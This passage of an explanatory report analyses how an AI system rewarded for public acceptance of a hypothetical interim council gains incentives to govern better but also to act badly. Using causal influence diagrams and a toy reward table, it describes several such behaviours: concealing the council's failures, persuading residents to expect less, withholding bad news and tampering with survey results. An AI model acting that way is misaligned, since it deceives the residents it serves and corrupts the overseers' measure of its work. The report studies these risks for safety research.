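# Why an AI rewarded for perceived legitimacy has reason to change what people believe

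## What perceived legitimacy is and why an AI might be made to track it

Perceived legitimacy is the belief among people subject to an authority that it has the right to rule. Social scientists also call it descriptive or sociological legitimacy. They distinguish it from normative legitimacy, which is actually having the right to rule, and a government can have either one without the other.

The difference between legitimacy and perceived legitimacy matters for AI because governments and companies now use AI systems to rank speech, screen applicants and sort claims, and the people who design or regulate those systems want them to serve authorities that deserve it. Public belief in an authority's legitimacy is an attractive guide because surveys can measure it. But a system whose score rises with that belief can raise the score either by helping the authority govern better or by changing what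 people know about the authority, what they expect of it, or what they tell pollsters.

### Two senses of legitimacy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, where ruling includes issuing rules and attaching costs to breaking them or benefits to keeping them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has this right. Buchanan and Keohane point out that when people disagree about whether the WTO is legitimate, they are disagreeing about whether it has the right to rule, not about what anyone believes.

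The public can be wrong about how an organisation behaves. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) cites Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron as companies that were upstanding in the public's eyes until their misconduct came out. Volkswagen had for years sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut the exhaust fumes while the test ran. Public opinion of the company fell after American regulators disclosed this in 2015, but the disclosure did not change what the company had done. The same can happen in government, for example if tax collectors pocket revenue without taxpayers knowing. A court that decides lawfully and fairly can also lose the public's confidence because of a false rumour about bribes.

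In this report, acceptance means perceived legitimacy as a quantity, such as the share of people who grant an authority's right to rule. Measured acceptance is the estimate of acceptance obtained from a survey or behavioural indicator. It can differ from acceptance itself because some people lie to pollsters and surveys miss others. A standard is what people require of an authority before they accept it, such as fair elections or honest officials.

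One well-known objection to the purely descriptive concept of legitimacy is that it leaves out people's standards, meaning their beliefs about what makes any institution justifiable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the political theorist David Beetham raised this objection. On his view, a power relationship is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of [people's] beliefs", which is different from people believing that it is legitimate. Suppose a resident holds that no official may take bribes, and accepts her local government because she has never heard of the bribes its officials take. She would tell a pollster that the government is legitimate, even though it isn't by her own standard.

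### A council, an AI system and a monthly survey

An interim council governs a hypothetical region until the region can hold elections. The council uses an AI system to run public services, which involves scheduling clinic appointments, processing permits and benefit claims, and sending out repair crews. The same system answers residents' questions and writes the council's announcements. Each month a polling office asks a sample of residents whether the council has the right to govern.

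AI researchers would call the council's system an *agent*, a system that takes in information and chooses actions that affect the world. The agent's *objective* is the quantity that its designers train or instruct it to make as large as possible. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training such systems, a program gives the agent a number, called the *reward*, after it acts. The training process repeatedly adjusts the agent so that actions that brought a high reward become more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule (usually far too complicated for anyone to write down) that links what the agent observes to what it does. When complaints about dirty water jump, one policy would lead the council's system to send a repair crew, while another would lead it to publish a reassuring notice.

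An agent has an *incentive* to influence something when doing so would improve its score. A chess program has an incentive to trap the opponent's queen but none to change the temperature of the room. This definition doesn't require the program to want anything, although the word suggests a wish in everyday speech. A trained system may not act on every incentive its objective creates, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

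The objective of the council's system could include acceptance in at least three ways. The literature on legitimacy does not distinguish them because it was not written for designing objectives.

The designers could reward the system for acceptance, giving it more reward the larger the share of residents who answer yes. Shorter waits at the clinic would increase its reward only if they increased that share.

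Acceptance could also work as a threshold for action. The system would have some other objective, such as shorter waits, but could take certain steps only while measured acceptance stayed above a fixed level. These steps might include collecting a new levy or demolishing condemned houses, and the system could not take them below that level, however much good they would do. Once acceptance was above the level, a further rise would not change what the system may do.

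In a third design, the system's job is to carry out the instructions of whichever body the residents regard as having the right to govern. For now that is the council. Once an elected assembly takes office and residents come to see it as the rightful government, the system should follow the assembly without anyone having to reprogram it.

Designers may switch from one of these to another without noticing. An engineer who tells the system to "serve the legitimate government", and uses the survey to find out which government that is, is using the survey as a pointer. A press officer who asks the same system to "build trust in the council" is making trust a quantity for it to raise. The difference is easy to miss because both requests sound like respect for public opinion.

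### The case for tracking acceptance

An old argument for caring about acceptance is that it explains why people obey when nobody is forcing them. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) argued that custom, personal advantage, affection and shared ideals are not a reliable enough basis for a system of rule, even together. He thought that people normally also believe the system is legitimate. He concluded from experience that every system of authority tries to cultivate this belief, which can rest on the legality of the rules, the sanctity of tradition, or devotion to an exceptional person.

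Weber meant this only as a description. He wrote that the definition of charismatic leadership depends on how followers regard their leader, not on how an ethical observer would judge him, and he was willing to class a possible swindler alongside revered prophets. He also proposed that sociology treat legitimacy as the probability that, to a relevant degree, the appropriate attitudes exist and the corresponding conduct follows. This definition is already close to something an engineer could use as a score.

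The social psychologist Tom Tyler (2006) argued in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* that people who see an authority as appropriate, proper and just feel they ought to defer to it, and so follow its rules voluntarily. It is difficult to influence people by power alone, he argued, and an authority is more effective in periods of scarcity, crisis and conflict if most people obey it most of the time out of a sense of obligation. In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, he argued that deterring people with punishment is costly and does little to secure compliance with the law.

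An interim council has practical reasons to care whether people see it as legitimate. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) points out that a government that rules mainly by coercion has to pay for surveillance, rewards and punishment, while one that people see as legitimate can expect cooperation with taxes, military service and health rules in an epidemic. The paper describes how Nairobi's city council lost acceptance in Karen-Langata, a wealthy suburb. The council was collecting about $13.3 million a year in service charges from ratepayers, but the suburb's residents could not find out where the money went, and rubbish lay uncollected while the roads fell apart. The residents' association sued, and the High Court forced the city to set up a joint fund with the suburb and to levy rates there only through that fund.

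Levi and her co-authors also measured acceptance, using a 2005 survey of 23,151 people interviewed face to face in 18 African countries. Respondents said how far they agreed that the tax department always has the right to make people pay taxes, that the police always have the right to make people obey the law, and that the courts always have the right to make decisions people abide by. The researchers reduced the five-point scale to two classes, those who accepted the right and those who doubted or rejected it. Their statistical model gave the average respondent a 74% chance of accepting the tax department's authority, 82% for the police and 78% for the courts.

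The researchers then looked at what went along with acceptance. Respondents who thought the government competent, meaning honest and likely to enforce its laws, were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept its authority than those who thought it corrupt and lax. The difference was about 8 points for believing that the government treated people fairly, and about 2 points for living in a household that had never gone without food in the past year, the researchers' indicator of how well the government actually performed.

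This supports the compliance argument only in part. The survey recorded willingness to obey, and Levi and colleagues had no data on whether the same people actually paid their taxes or obeyed the police. A correlation at one moment also cannot show which belief produced which. The strongest predictors were competence and fairness as respondents perceived them. Weber warned against inferring belief from behaviour, since people may fake loyalty out of opportunism, or submit because they are helpless and see no alternative. Some of the residents who tell the polling office that the council has the right to govern may say so only because they are afraid of it.

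Pollsters can also measure acceptance repeatedly, which is another advantage. Afrobarometer (2021), the research network behind the 2005 survey, put almost the same tax question to people in 18 countries in 2019 and 2020. On average, 61% agreed and 32% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 36% in Angola to 89% in Sierra Leone, so the question does distinguish between authorities. Afrobarometer (2022) reported nearly the same split, 61% to 33%, in a larger sample of 34 countries. The drop from 74% to 61% does not show a trend, because one figure is a model's prediction for an average respondent and the other is a plain count. An objective tied to such a question would follow changes in public opinion, unlike one that fixed the rightful government permanently.

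Defenders of tracking acceptance have a further argument, which may be the one most likely to appeal to AI designers. Philosophers do not agree on what gives anyone the right to rule. Applied to the interim council, some of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey give quite different verdicts:

- John Locke made legitimate rule depend on consent. Nobody asked the residents, so unless their staying put counts as tacit consent, the council has a problem.
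- For Thomas Hobbes a sovereign is legitimate as long as it protects the people under it. A council that keeps the peace passes.
- Joseph Raz holds that an authority is justified when people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, if they follow its directives than if they judge for themselves. The council might pass on flood warnings and fail on school curricula.
- John Rawls asks whether power follows a constitution whose essentials free and equal citizens could reasonably endorse, and an interim council may not have a constitution yet.

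Surveys of the field do not establish one theory as correct either. In *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) review theories that ground legitimacy in the will of citizens and theories that ground it in getting decisions right. They find that citizens can will something harmful, and that the evidence seldom shows which political decision is right. They turn to the philosopher Fabienne Peter's hybrid theory, but find that it needs repair too. A designer who writes one of these theories into an AI's objective imposes it on everyone in the region, including those who would reject it. The argument for measuring acceptance instead is that it lets residents apply their own standards.

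Buchanan and Keohane start from the same disagreement, but their answer to it does not help the case much. They argue that people with different moral outlooks can still coordinate their support for an institution, provided they do not insist that it be fully just. They look for a standard that people can reach from many moral positions and that is less demanding than justice, but it is still a standard for whether an institution *has* the right to rule. They want the public to adopt it because, in a democratic era, an international body thrives only if democratic publics see it as legitimate. They do not propose to derive it from a poll.

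These arguments support different designs. If the worry is non-compliance, the natural response is to try to raise acceptance, because every additional willing taxpayer makes governing cheaper. The worry that engineers will impose their own theory of rightful rule is a reason to use acceptance as a pointer or a threshold, but not a reason to raise it. None of the writers on compliance had an AI's reward in mind, so the step from "acceptance makes governing easier" to "reward an AI for acceptance" is an extrapolation from their work.

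### Legitimacy as an aim of regulation

The published proposal closest to that step is a legal one. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the law scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that AI systems already govern, since they allocate attention, filter applicants and triage claims, and that lawmakers should therefore make legitimacy an explicit aim of AI regulation. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that its exercise is rightful.

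Abiri separates this aim from alignment, the technical project of getting AI systems to pursue the right objectives and behave safely. Legitimacy concerns what right somebody has to set those objectives, and whether the people who live under the system accept that right. Abiri's main example is social media. Platforms gave many more people the means to speak and organise, but a crisis of trust followed because the public asked why a handful of firms should decide who gets seen. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could lose public trust for the same reason.

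The proposal has three principles. Integration means making the rules for an AI system in an institution the public already recognises as entitled to make rules, such as a legislature or an agency with a public rulemaking procedure. Familiarity means publishing those rules in plain language and in forms people have learned to trust, with a record of what changed and why. Contestation means giving people a credible way to have decisions reviewed. For example, a resident whose permit application was turned down by the council's AI would know how to challenge the refusal, get an impartial review by a published deadline, and receive reasons and a remedy.

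Abiri recognises that appearances alone may change what people believe. He cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that in China "pure" legality, without guarantees of rights or independent courts, raised perceived legitimacy even for the censorship of online speech, although cues of fair treatment raised it more. Abiri expects acceptance to rise somewhat whenever governments put AI under visible legal forms, but he also warns of "legitimacy-washing", where an organisation publishes policies and convenes review boards that do not constrain what it does.

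The proposal is addressed to legislators and regulators, and its instruments are statutes, agency rules, industry codes and appeal bodies. It contains no reward signal and doesn't suggest training an AI to increase public acceptance. Abiri writes that "law cannot manufacture trust" and claims only that law can arrange the conditions under which people may come to recognise an authority. Many of the article's practical tests, such as whether people know where the rules are, whether they can challenge a decision and whether they sometimes win, don't require an opinion poll. A regulator following this advice works on the institution and leaves people to decide whether to accept its authority. But an AI whose reward is the survey result receives the same reward however people came to their beliefs.

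Abiri is also mostly concerned with whether people accept rule *by* AI systems and the firms that build them. In the council's region, the issue is whether people accept rule by the council, which uses the AI as its instrument.

### Acceptance is not the right to rule

Stone and Mittelstadt think that much of the writing on automated decision systems wrongly treats legitimacy as public acceptance. By these systems they mean any that use computation to make or help make decisions about people, from university admissions to pre-trial detention. Somebody who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate, they observe, is claiming that the practice itself is wrong, not reporting that others disapprove of it. Beliefs about legitimacy are beliefs that some set of conditions has been met, so the conditions come first. A researcher who studies only the beliefs never asks what the conditions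 are or whether anyone has met them.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public belief is at best a rough guide to who deserves authority. If the public is usually right, polling it is an easy way to test legitimacy without settling the theory. But the public is sometimes badly wrong, as it was about Volkswagen, and automated systems make such mistakes more likely. People grow reluctant to question an institution once it is part of their daily routine, a tendency Stone and Mittelstadt call embeddedness. Automation makes decisions seem objective even when they may not be, and the use of large datasets can add to this impression. Companies often keep the workings of their systems secret, so outsiders have little to go on. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore recommend working out the conditions for legitimate automated power independently of prevailing attitudes, and then auditing decision-makers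 against them.

They would keep the descriptive concept, because people's willingness to use a system depends on what they think of those who run it, and public disapproval can force an institution to change, as it did in the campaigns over sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple. They do not claim to have a finished replacement. They examine three normative theories and find that consent often fails, because people rarely understand automated systems and rarely have a choice about them. Public reason, the idea that power needs a justification all reasonable citizens could accept, leaves many of the questions open. They are cautiously optimistic only about democratic authorisation. A designer who accepts their critique therefore still has no formula to replace the survey.

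Their objection is more serious for some uses of acceptance than for others. A council that rewards its AI for raising acceptance because willing taxpayers cost less to govern need not claim that the survey shows it has any right to govern. It can concede the whole argument and carry on. Levi and colleagues give a reason to be uneasy about that, since legitimacy in their sense implies only that people acquiesce in power, and governments have often used it to win support for morally dubious laws. The objection is more serious where acceptance is a threshold or a pointer, because those designs make sense only if residents' acceptance bears on what the council may do, or on whether the council is the body the AI should obey. The permission is hollow if residents accept the council because they do not know what it has done or, more awkwardly, because of what it has told them.

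The factors on Stone and Mittelstadt's list can mislead the public without anyone intending it. Residents of the council's region would face another, because the AI system whose work they are judging also writes the announcements from which they learn how the council is doing. If the survey sets the system's reward, it gets more reward whenever an announcement wins somebody over.

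## Why rewarding acceptance rewards changing beliefs

Suppose the designers of the council's system make its reward equal to the survey result. If 60% of residents say the council has the right to govern, the reward is 0.6. To work out what behaviour this encourages, the designers need to know what the system's actions can change and which of those changes affect the reward. They can show both in a causal influence diagram.

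A causal influence diagram is a set of labelled points, called nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. The arrows never form a loop, so nothing in the diagram can cause itself. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues from the AI company DeepMind, uses three kinds of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node stands for a quantity that the agent maximises, and every other node stands for some feature of the world.

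### The council's diagram

Researchers have drawn such diagrams for systems such as recommendation algorithms and fitness apps. The council's diagram has seven nodes. The *action*, which is the decision node, is whatever the system does in a given month, such as sending out a repair crew or publishing a notice. *Conduct* is how well the council actually governs, including the services that the system runs for it. *Believed conduct* is how well residents think the council governs, and the *standard* is how well they require it to govern. *Acceptance* and *measured acceptance* keep their earlier meanings, and the *reward* is the utility node.

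Four chains of arrows lead from the action to the reward:

- action → conduct → believed conduct → acceptance → measured acceptance → reward
- action → believed conduct → acceptance → measured acceptance → reward
- action → standard → acceptance → measured acceptance → reward
- action → measured acceptance → reward

The designers have the longest causal chain in mind. A crew replaces a broken water main, so the council's conduct improves. Residents see that the water is clean, or hear it from neighbours, and think better of the council. Some who used to reject its authority now accept it, the survey records the change, and the reward rises.

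The action also affects believed conduct directly, because the same system writes the council's announcements and answers residents' questions. A notice that the water is safe can change what its readers believe even if nobody ever repairs a pipe.

Announcements can also change the standard residents hold the council to, for example with a reminder that the previous government kept only one clinic open, or an argument that no interim body could do better. A reader who is convinced asks less of the council and may accept it, even though her opinion of its conduct hasn't changed.

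The arrow from the action to measured acceptance represents ways the system could change the measurement without changing residents' minds. The polling office might draw its sample from benefit records that the system maintains. The system could then affect who answers the survey by keeping some records up to date and neglecting others. Or the office might store the answers on a server that the system can write to. Careful designers would close these routes, but the diagram should include the arrow until they are sure the routes are closed.

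Conduct affects acceptance only through what residents believe about it. Better government raises acceptance only if residents believe that government has improved, and bribery lowers acceptance only if residents find out about it. Because the reward depends on acceptance, the system can also increase its reward by changing those beliefs directly.

Among other things, the diagram leaves out that residents who have had good clinics for a while may come to require them, which would add an arrow from conduct to the standard. Reform would then earn even less, because the higher standard would offset part of the gain from better clinics.

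British policing offers a human precedent. In April 2009, trust and confidence in the police, as measured by surveys, became the core performance indicator for forces in England and Wales. In *Influencing Trust and Confidence in the London Metropolitan Police*, Hohl, Bradford and Stanko (2010) asked how the police could raise such a figure among the many people who rarely meet an officer. They reported a spring 2008 experiment for the Metropolitan Police that tested delivering newsletters about local policing to homes in seven London wards. Overall confidence and people's views of how well the police engaged with the community both improved. The newsletters also seem to have limited a fall in people's ratings of police effectiveness.

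This is evidence that communication can change beliefs. It is not evidence that empty claims would work as well, since the newsletters reported on real operations that addressed local concerns. But an agent rewarded for the confidence figure would gain equally from a leaflet and from police work if both reduced a fall in confidence by the same amount.

### A test for incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an incentive to influence something in terms of whether an agent would use its decision to control some variable, X. That depends on whether controlling X would be useful to the agent and whether the agent can do it. An earlier definition considered only usefulness. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a chess program, which under that definition always has an incentive to make its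 opponent resign at once, even if it has no way of doing so.

The 2021 definition combines the two conditions. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \text{ if } X = X_d] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Here U is the agent's total utility, E denotes expected value, and an optimal policy is one that maximizes the expected value of U. Both sides are calculated for an agent that follows such a policy and has only the information available to it when it decides. X_d is the value X would have taken if the agent had made a different decision, d. The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility. The left-hand side is what its expected utility would be if X took the value X_d while every other effect of its actual decision stayed the same. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on X affects its expected utility.

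The word "instrumental" means that controlling X is a way to gain utility. Changes that don't affect the score don't count, even if every optimal policy causes them. Repair crews may frighten off pigeons when they dig up a street, but the system has no incentive to frighten pigeons unless pigeons somehow affect the survey.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point the same way) from the decision through X to a utility node. In the council's diagram, conduct, believed conduct, the standard, acceptance and measured acceptance each lie on such a path. The survey reward therefore admits incentives to govern better, to change what residents believe, to change what they require, and to change the survey results.

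Everitt and colleagues apply the test to an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a social media user, with clicks as its reward. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence opinions. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up strong feelings would raise the click rate. The designers wanted only to match posts to each user's interests. The algorithm's choices can't affect the opinions the user held beforehand, so the test correctly shows no incentive to control those. The council's diagram has much the same structure, with residents' beliefs in place of opinions and survey answers in place of clicks.

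A system can have reason to change what people believe even if its reward isn't based on their opinions. In their 2019 paper, Everitt, Ortega and their co-authors consider a question-answering system rewarded only for correct answers. If people trust the system and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may pull out, and the company may fail because of the prediction. The answer would then be correct, and the system would get its reward.

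### What the test cannot show

If a diagram has no directed path from the decision through X to the utility, then either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility. In both cases, replacing X with X_d leaves the expected utility unchanged, so there is no incentive to control X, whatever numbers are attached to the arrows. If the designers of the council's system were certain that it could influence the survey only through residents' opinions, they could delete the arrow from its decision to the survey. There would then be no incentive to tamper with the survey directly.

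When a path is present, the theorem guarantees only that an incentive exists under some set of numbers. Carey and colleagues prove this by constructing one such set. Each node on the path copies the value of the node before it, every other node is fixed at zero, and the agent gets a utility of 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0. Every node on that path matters to the score. With the same arrows and different numbers, some of them might not matter at all. For example, residents may hold their standard on religious grounds and ignore everything the council publishes about it. Everitt and colleagues therefore write that a diagram *admits* an incentive, and say "there is an incentive" only of a full model, which specifies how each variable responds to the others.

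Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram also cannot rank incentives by strength, and that whoever draws it must already know the causal relationships. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adds that it is often unclear which nodes to draw. For example, the council's diagram separates residents' opinion of the council from the standard they hold it to, but a real resident may lower her standard because she has grown fond of the council.

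To learn whether the survey reward favours governing well over the alternatives, then, the designers need numbers as well as arrows.

### Four ways to raise the score

Let conduct, believed conduct and the standard each run from 0 to 1, and let

acceptance = 0.5 + believed conduct − standard

If the council seems to residents to govern exactly as well as they require, half of them accept it, and the more it seems to exceed that standard, the more of them accept it. All the numbers here are made up, and the formula is about the simplest one that makes acceptance depend on both how well the council seems to govern and how well residents require it to govern.

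The formula has a counterpart in research on public services. In *The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model and Citizen Satisfaction with Public Services*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe the leading explanation of citizens' satisfaction, which is that people compare how well a service seems to perform with what they expected of it. *Testing the expectancy disconfirmation model of citizen satisfaction with local government* (2006) found that the data fitted this model when the gap was calculated by subtracting expectations from performance, but not when it was measured as people themselves perceived it. Satisfaction with a service is also different from accepting somebody's right to rule. The formula is therefore a plausible illustration rather than a measured law.

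At the start, conduct, believed conduct and the standard are all 0.4, so acceptance is 0.5. The system can take one of four actions.

Reform means running the services better, for example by clearing the backlog of benefit claims. Conduct rises to 0.5, and residents notice, so believed conduct also rises to 0.5. Concealing failures leaves conduct unchanged but raises believed conduct to 0.6, perhaps because the system stops publishing waiting times and issues positive bulletins instead. Persuading people to expect less lowers the standard to 0.15. Altering the survey leaves residents' opinions unchanged but makes the polling office report 0.8, whatever they answered.

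| Action | Conduct | Believed conduct | Standard | Acceptance | Measured acceptance (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Conceal failures | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Persuade people to expect less | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Alter the survey | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Reform is the only action that improves how the council governs, but it ranks last of the four under the objective. It still earns more reward than doing nothing, so a designer who compared the system only with an idle one would see the reward and the quality of government rise together. Altering the survey ranks first and resembles what AI researchers call reward tampering, which is gaining reward by interfering with the process that computes it. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained system would find and choose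 the top-ranked action.

The designers can use these numbers to test for an instrumental control incentive. Suppose they have secured the survey, so the system's best remaining action is to lower the standard, which earns a reward of 0.75. If the standard instead had the value it would have had under reform, 0.4, and everything else stayed the same, acceptance would fall to 0.5. Because this changes the reward, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the standard. It also has one on believed conduct, because replacing believed conduct with the 0.6 that concealment would have produced raises acceptance to 0.95.

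If the system can alter the survey, doing so is the optimal action, and the reward is 0.8 whatever residents think. Changing the value of believed conduct or of the standard does not affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to change beliefs, even though the diagram still contains the paths through them.

Letting the system combine actions does little to encourage reform. With the survey secured, concealing failures and lowering the standard together bring acceptance to 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.95. Acceptance is a share of residents and can't exceed 1, so reform could add at most 0.05.

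### When reform wins

Changing one number can put reform first. Suppose that reform raises conduct and believed conduct to 0.75 instead of 0.5, perhaps because the backlog of claims was residents' main complaint and the system can clear it in a month. Acceptance then rises to 0.5 + 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.85, more than any other action earns, so the same objective now favours good government. In this example, reform overtakes concealment when conduct exceeds 0.6, persuasion when it exceeds 0.65, and altering the survey when it exceeds 0.7.

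If the designers subtract a penalty from the reward for the resources each action uses, reform earns the highest reward only if the penalty for concealment exceeds the penalty for reform by more than 0.1, the penalty for persuasion by more than 0.15, and the penalty for altering the survey by more than 0.2. In practice, reform would probably have the largest penalty, because a new water main takes a crew several weeks, while the system can write a notice in seconds.

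The system's incentive to change beliefs also depends on how much power it has over them. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems whose outputs hardly affect people will probably have no incentive to change them, because doing so would be impossible or not worth the effort, while a system that can influence people easily will often have such an incentive. Imagine an early version of the council's system that writes clumsy announcements and has no access to the survey. Concealment raises believed conduct only to 0.45, and persuasion lowers the standard only to 0.35. Both give an acceptance of 0.55, so reform ranks first with 0.6. The designers watch the system mend pipes for a year and conclude that their objective works. Then they replace it with a version that writes much better, and the ranking changes to the one in the table, even though the objective is the same.

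Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the general form of this problem. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The survey reward is consequentialist, since an acceptance of 0.7 earns the same whether it comes from honest work or a cover-up. The paper sets out conditions under which almost any fixed consequentialist objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Under those conditions random behaviour is safe, because serious harm takes competence. For example, an AI system that maintains the software for a power grid might cause some small hiccups if it acted at random, but it would struggle even to get a code change approved. In their model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents catastrophe and also produces valuable results,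 much as the clumsy version of the council's system does. Their theorems concern disasters far worse than a misinformed region, so they support the pattern in the council example but not its particular numbers.

The ranking also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose concealment comes to light after two months, and believed conduct then falls to 0.2 because residents resent the deception. Concealment would earn 0.7 a month for two months and 0.3 a month after that. Over two months it would earn 1.4, against 1.2 for reform, but over six months it would earn 2.6, against 3.6 for reform. A longer horizon favours reform here because the hidden fact can come out. It doesn't help in the same way against persuasion, because residents can come to expect less without being told anything false. If the lower standard lasted, persuasion would earn 4.5 over the six months.

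Planning further ahead also makes it worthwhile to change beliefs gradually. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender system can't get a user addicted in a single step, but a capable one might shift a user over many steps. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that makes agents optimise only one step at a time. The paper uses the graphical test to prove that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has control incentives over all later states, while an agent trained with this method has them only over the current state.

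### Influence and manipulation

Every action in the table except altering the survey works by changing what residents believe or what they require. This includes reform, which raises acceptance only because residents find out about it. An action can therefore change people's minds without being manipulative.

Honest communication also raises acceptance by changing beliefs. Suppose the council has improved its conduct to 0.5, but residents haven't heard and still put it at 0.4. An accurate notice listing the repairs would raise believed conduct to 0.5 and acceptance from 0.5 to 0.6. Hohl and colleagues argue that police newsletters should be comprehensible, truthful, appropriate to the situation and sincere, and that people will quickly see through those that aren't.

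Designers could remove the system's incentive to influence residents' beliefs by barring it from communicating with them, but then it couldn't tell them to boil their water. Carroll and colleagues observe that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that this influence is often what makes it useful. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what its pupils believe, and it would be useless if their beliefs stayed the same. People can also agree to be influenced, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. These cases count against some researchers' proposal to class all intentional influence as manipulation.

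The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion in the usual way. Manipulation means influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. According to the report, researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

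Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they depend on four factors. The first is whether the system has an *incentive* to change the person. The second is *intent*, which they attribute to a system that behaves as if it were planning how the change will serve its objective, without claiming that it has a mind. The third is *covertness*, the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The fourth is *harm*, which is difficult to judge because doing so requires deciding which changes of belief are for the better.

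The council's options differ most in how covert they are. Concealing failures works only while residents don't know about it. Carroll and colleagues count an attempt to influence someone as persuasion if she knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it. Altering the survey deceives the council, but it doesn't manipulate residents because it doesn't influence them.

Persuading people to expect less is harder to classify, because it may or may not be manipulation. Suppose residents require a clinic within ten minutes' walk of every house, which the council could never afford. An open account of what clinics cost might lead them to ask for less, and few people would call that manipulation. But a long series of stories about regions where government has collapsed could lower the standard just as much, even if every story were true. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which somebody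 who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes. Either the cost account or the stories would lower the residents' standard from 0.4 to 0.15, and the system would receive the same reward of 0.75.

The reward depends on whether beliefs move in the council's favour, not on whether they become more accurate. Suppose the council governs worse than residents think, with conduct at 0.3 and believed conduct still at 0.4. An honest report would lower believed conduct to 0.3 and acceptance from 0.5 to 0.4, so the system would get more reward by saying nothing.

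## How close the parallel with reward tampering is

Altering the survey is clearly reward tampering. Concealing failures and persuading residents to expect less raise the reward by changing what residents think. Whether that counts as tampering depends on what the designers wanted from the survey.

### Changing the reward function or changing its input

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can tamper with the reward function (RF), the program that takes in information about the world and outputs the number the agent maximises (reward function tampering), or with the information that program receives (RF-input tampering).

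The running example in "Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. The reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area multiplied by one parameter, plus the number of rocks multiplied by another, and each parameter is either +1 or −1. The parameters start at the wrong values, which reward rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects them. But each parameter also has its own square on the grid, and the agent can flip the parameter by stepping there. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent gets the most reward by setting both parameters to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

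In the version with input tampering, the program counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to the view, as if it had taped pictures to the lens. The program is unchanged, but it counts diamonds that aren't there. Everitt and colleagues give a more practical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving.

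The residents of the council's region act rather like a reward function. Each one compares what she believes about the council's conduct with her standard and answers yes or no. Her standard is like a parameter of that function. Once the system has persuaded her to expect less, conduct that used to earn a no earns a yes, much as a rock earns +1 after the agent has stepped on the right square. Concealing failures is more like taping a picture to the lens, because she still applies her old standard, but to conduct that never happened. Altering the survey also corrupts an input, but at a later step. The program that sets the reward uses the polling office's figure, which no longer reflects what residents answered.

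People's standards can change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment with one condition designed to make people's moral judgements stricter, one designed to make them more lenient, and a control. The shifts in judgement persisted for 14 days. Participants rated how immoral something was and how much punishment it deserved, not whether a government had the right to rule, so the experiment makes it plausible, but does not demonstrate, that an AI could lower a political standard.

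The sorting also depends on what the designers count as part of the reward function. If only the program counts, residents' minds are part of the world it measures, and lowering their standard is another way to corrupt its input. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) instead reserves the word *wireheading* for interference with the measurement itself. It treats exploiting a measure that works as designed but captures the goal badly as a more ordinary kind of reward hacking. By this definition, only altering the survey is wireheading, because a survey that accurately records acceptance won by a cover-up is working as designed.

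The distinction matters because the fixes differ. According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the fix for wireheading is to keep the system from controlling its own reward signal, while the other kind of reward hacking requires a better choice of reward. The council's designers can lock the polling office's server, but that does nothing about residents who sincerely believe a misleading announcement.

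### Tampering needs an intended task

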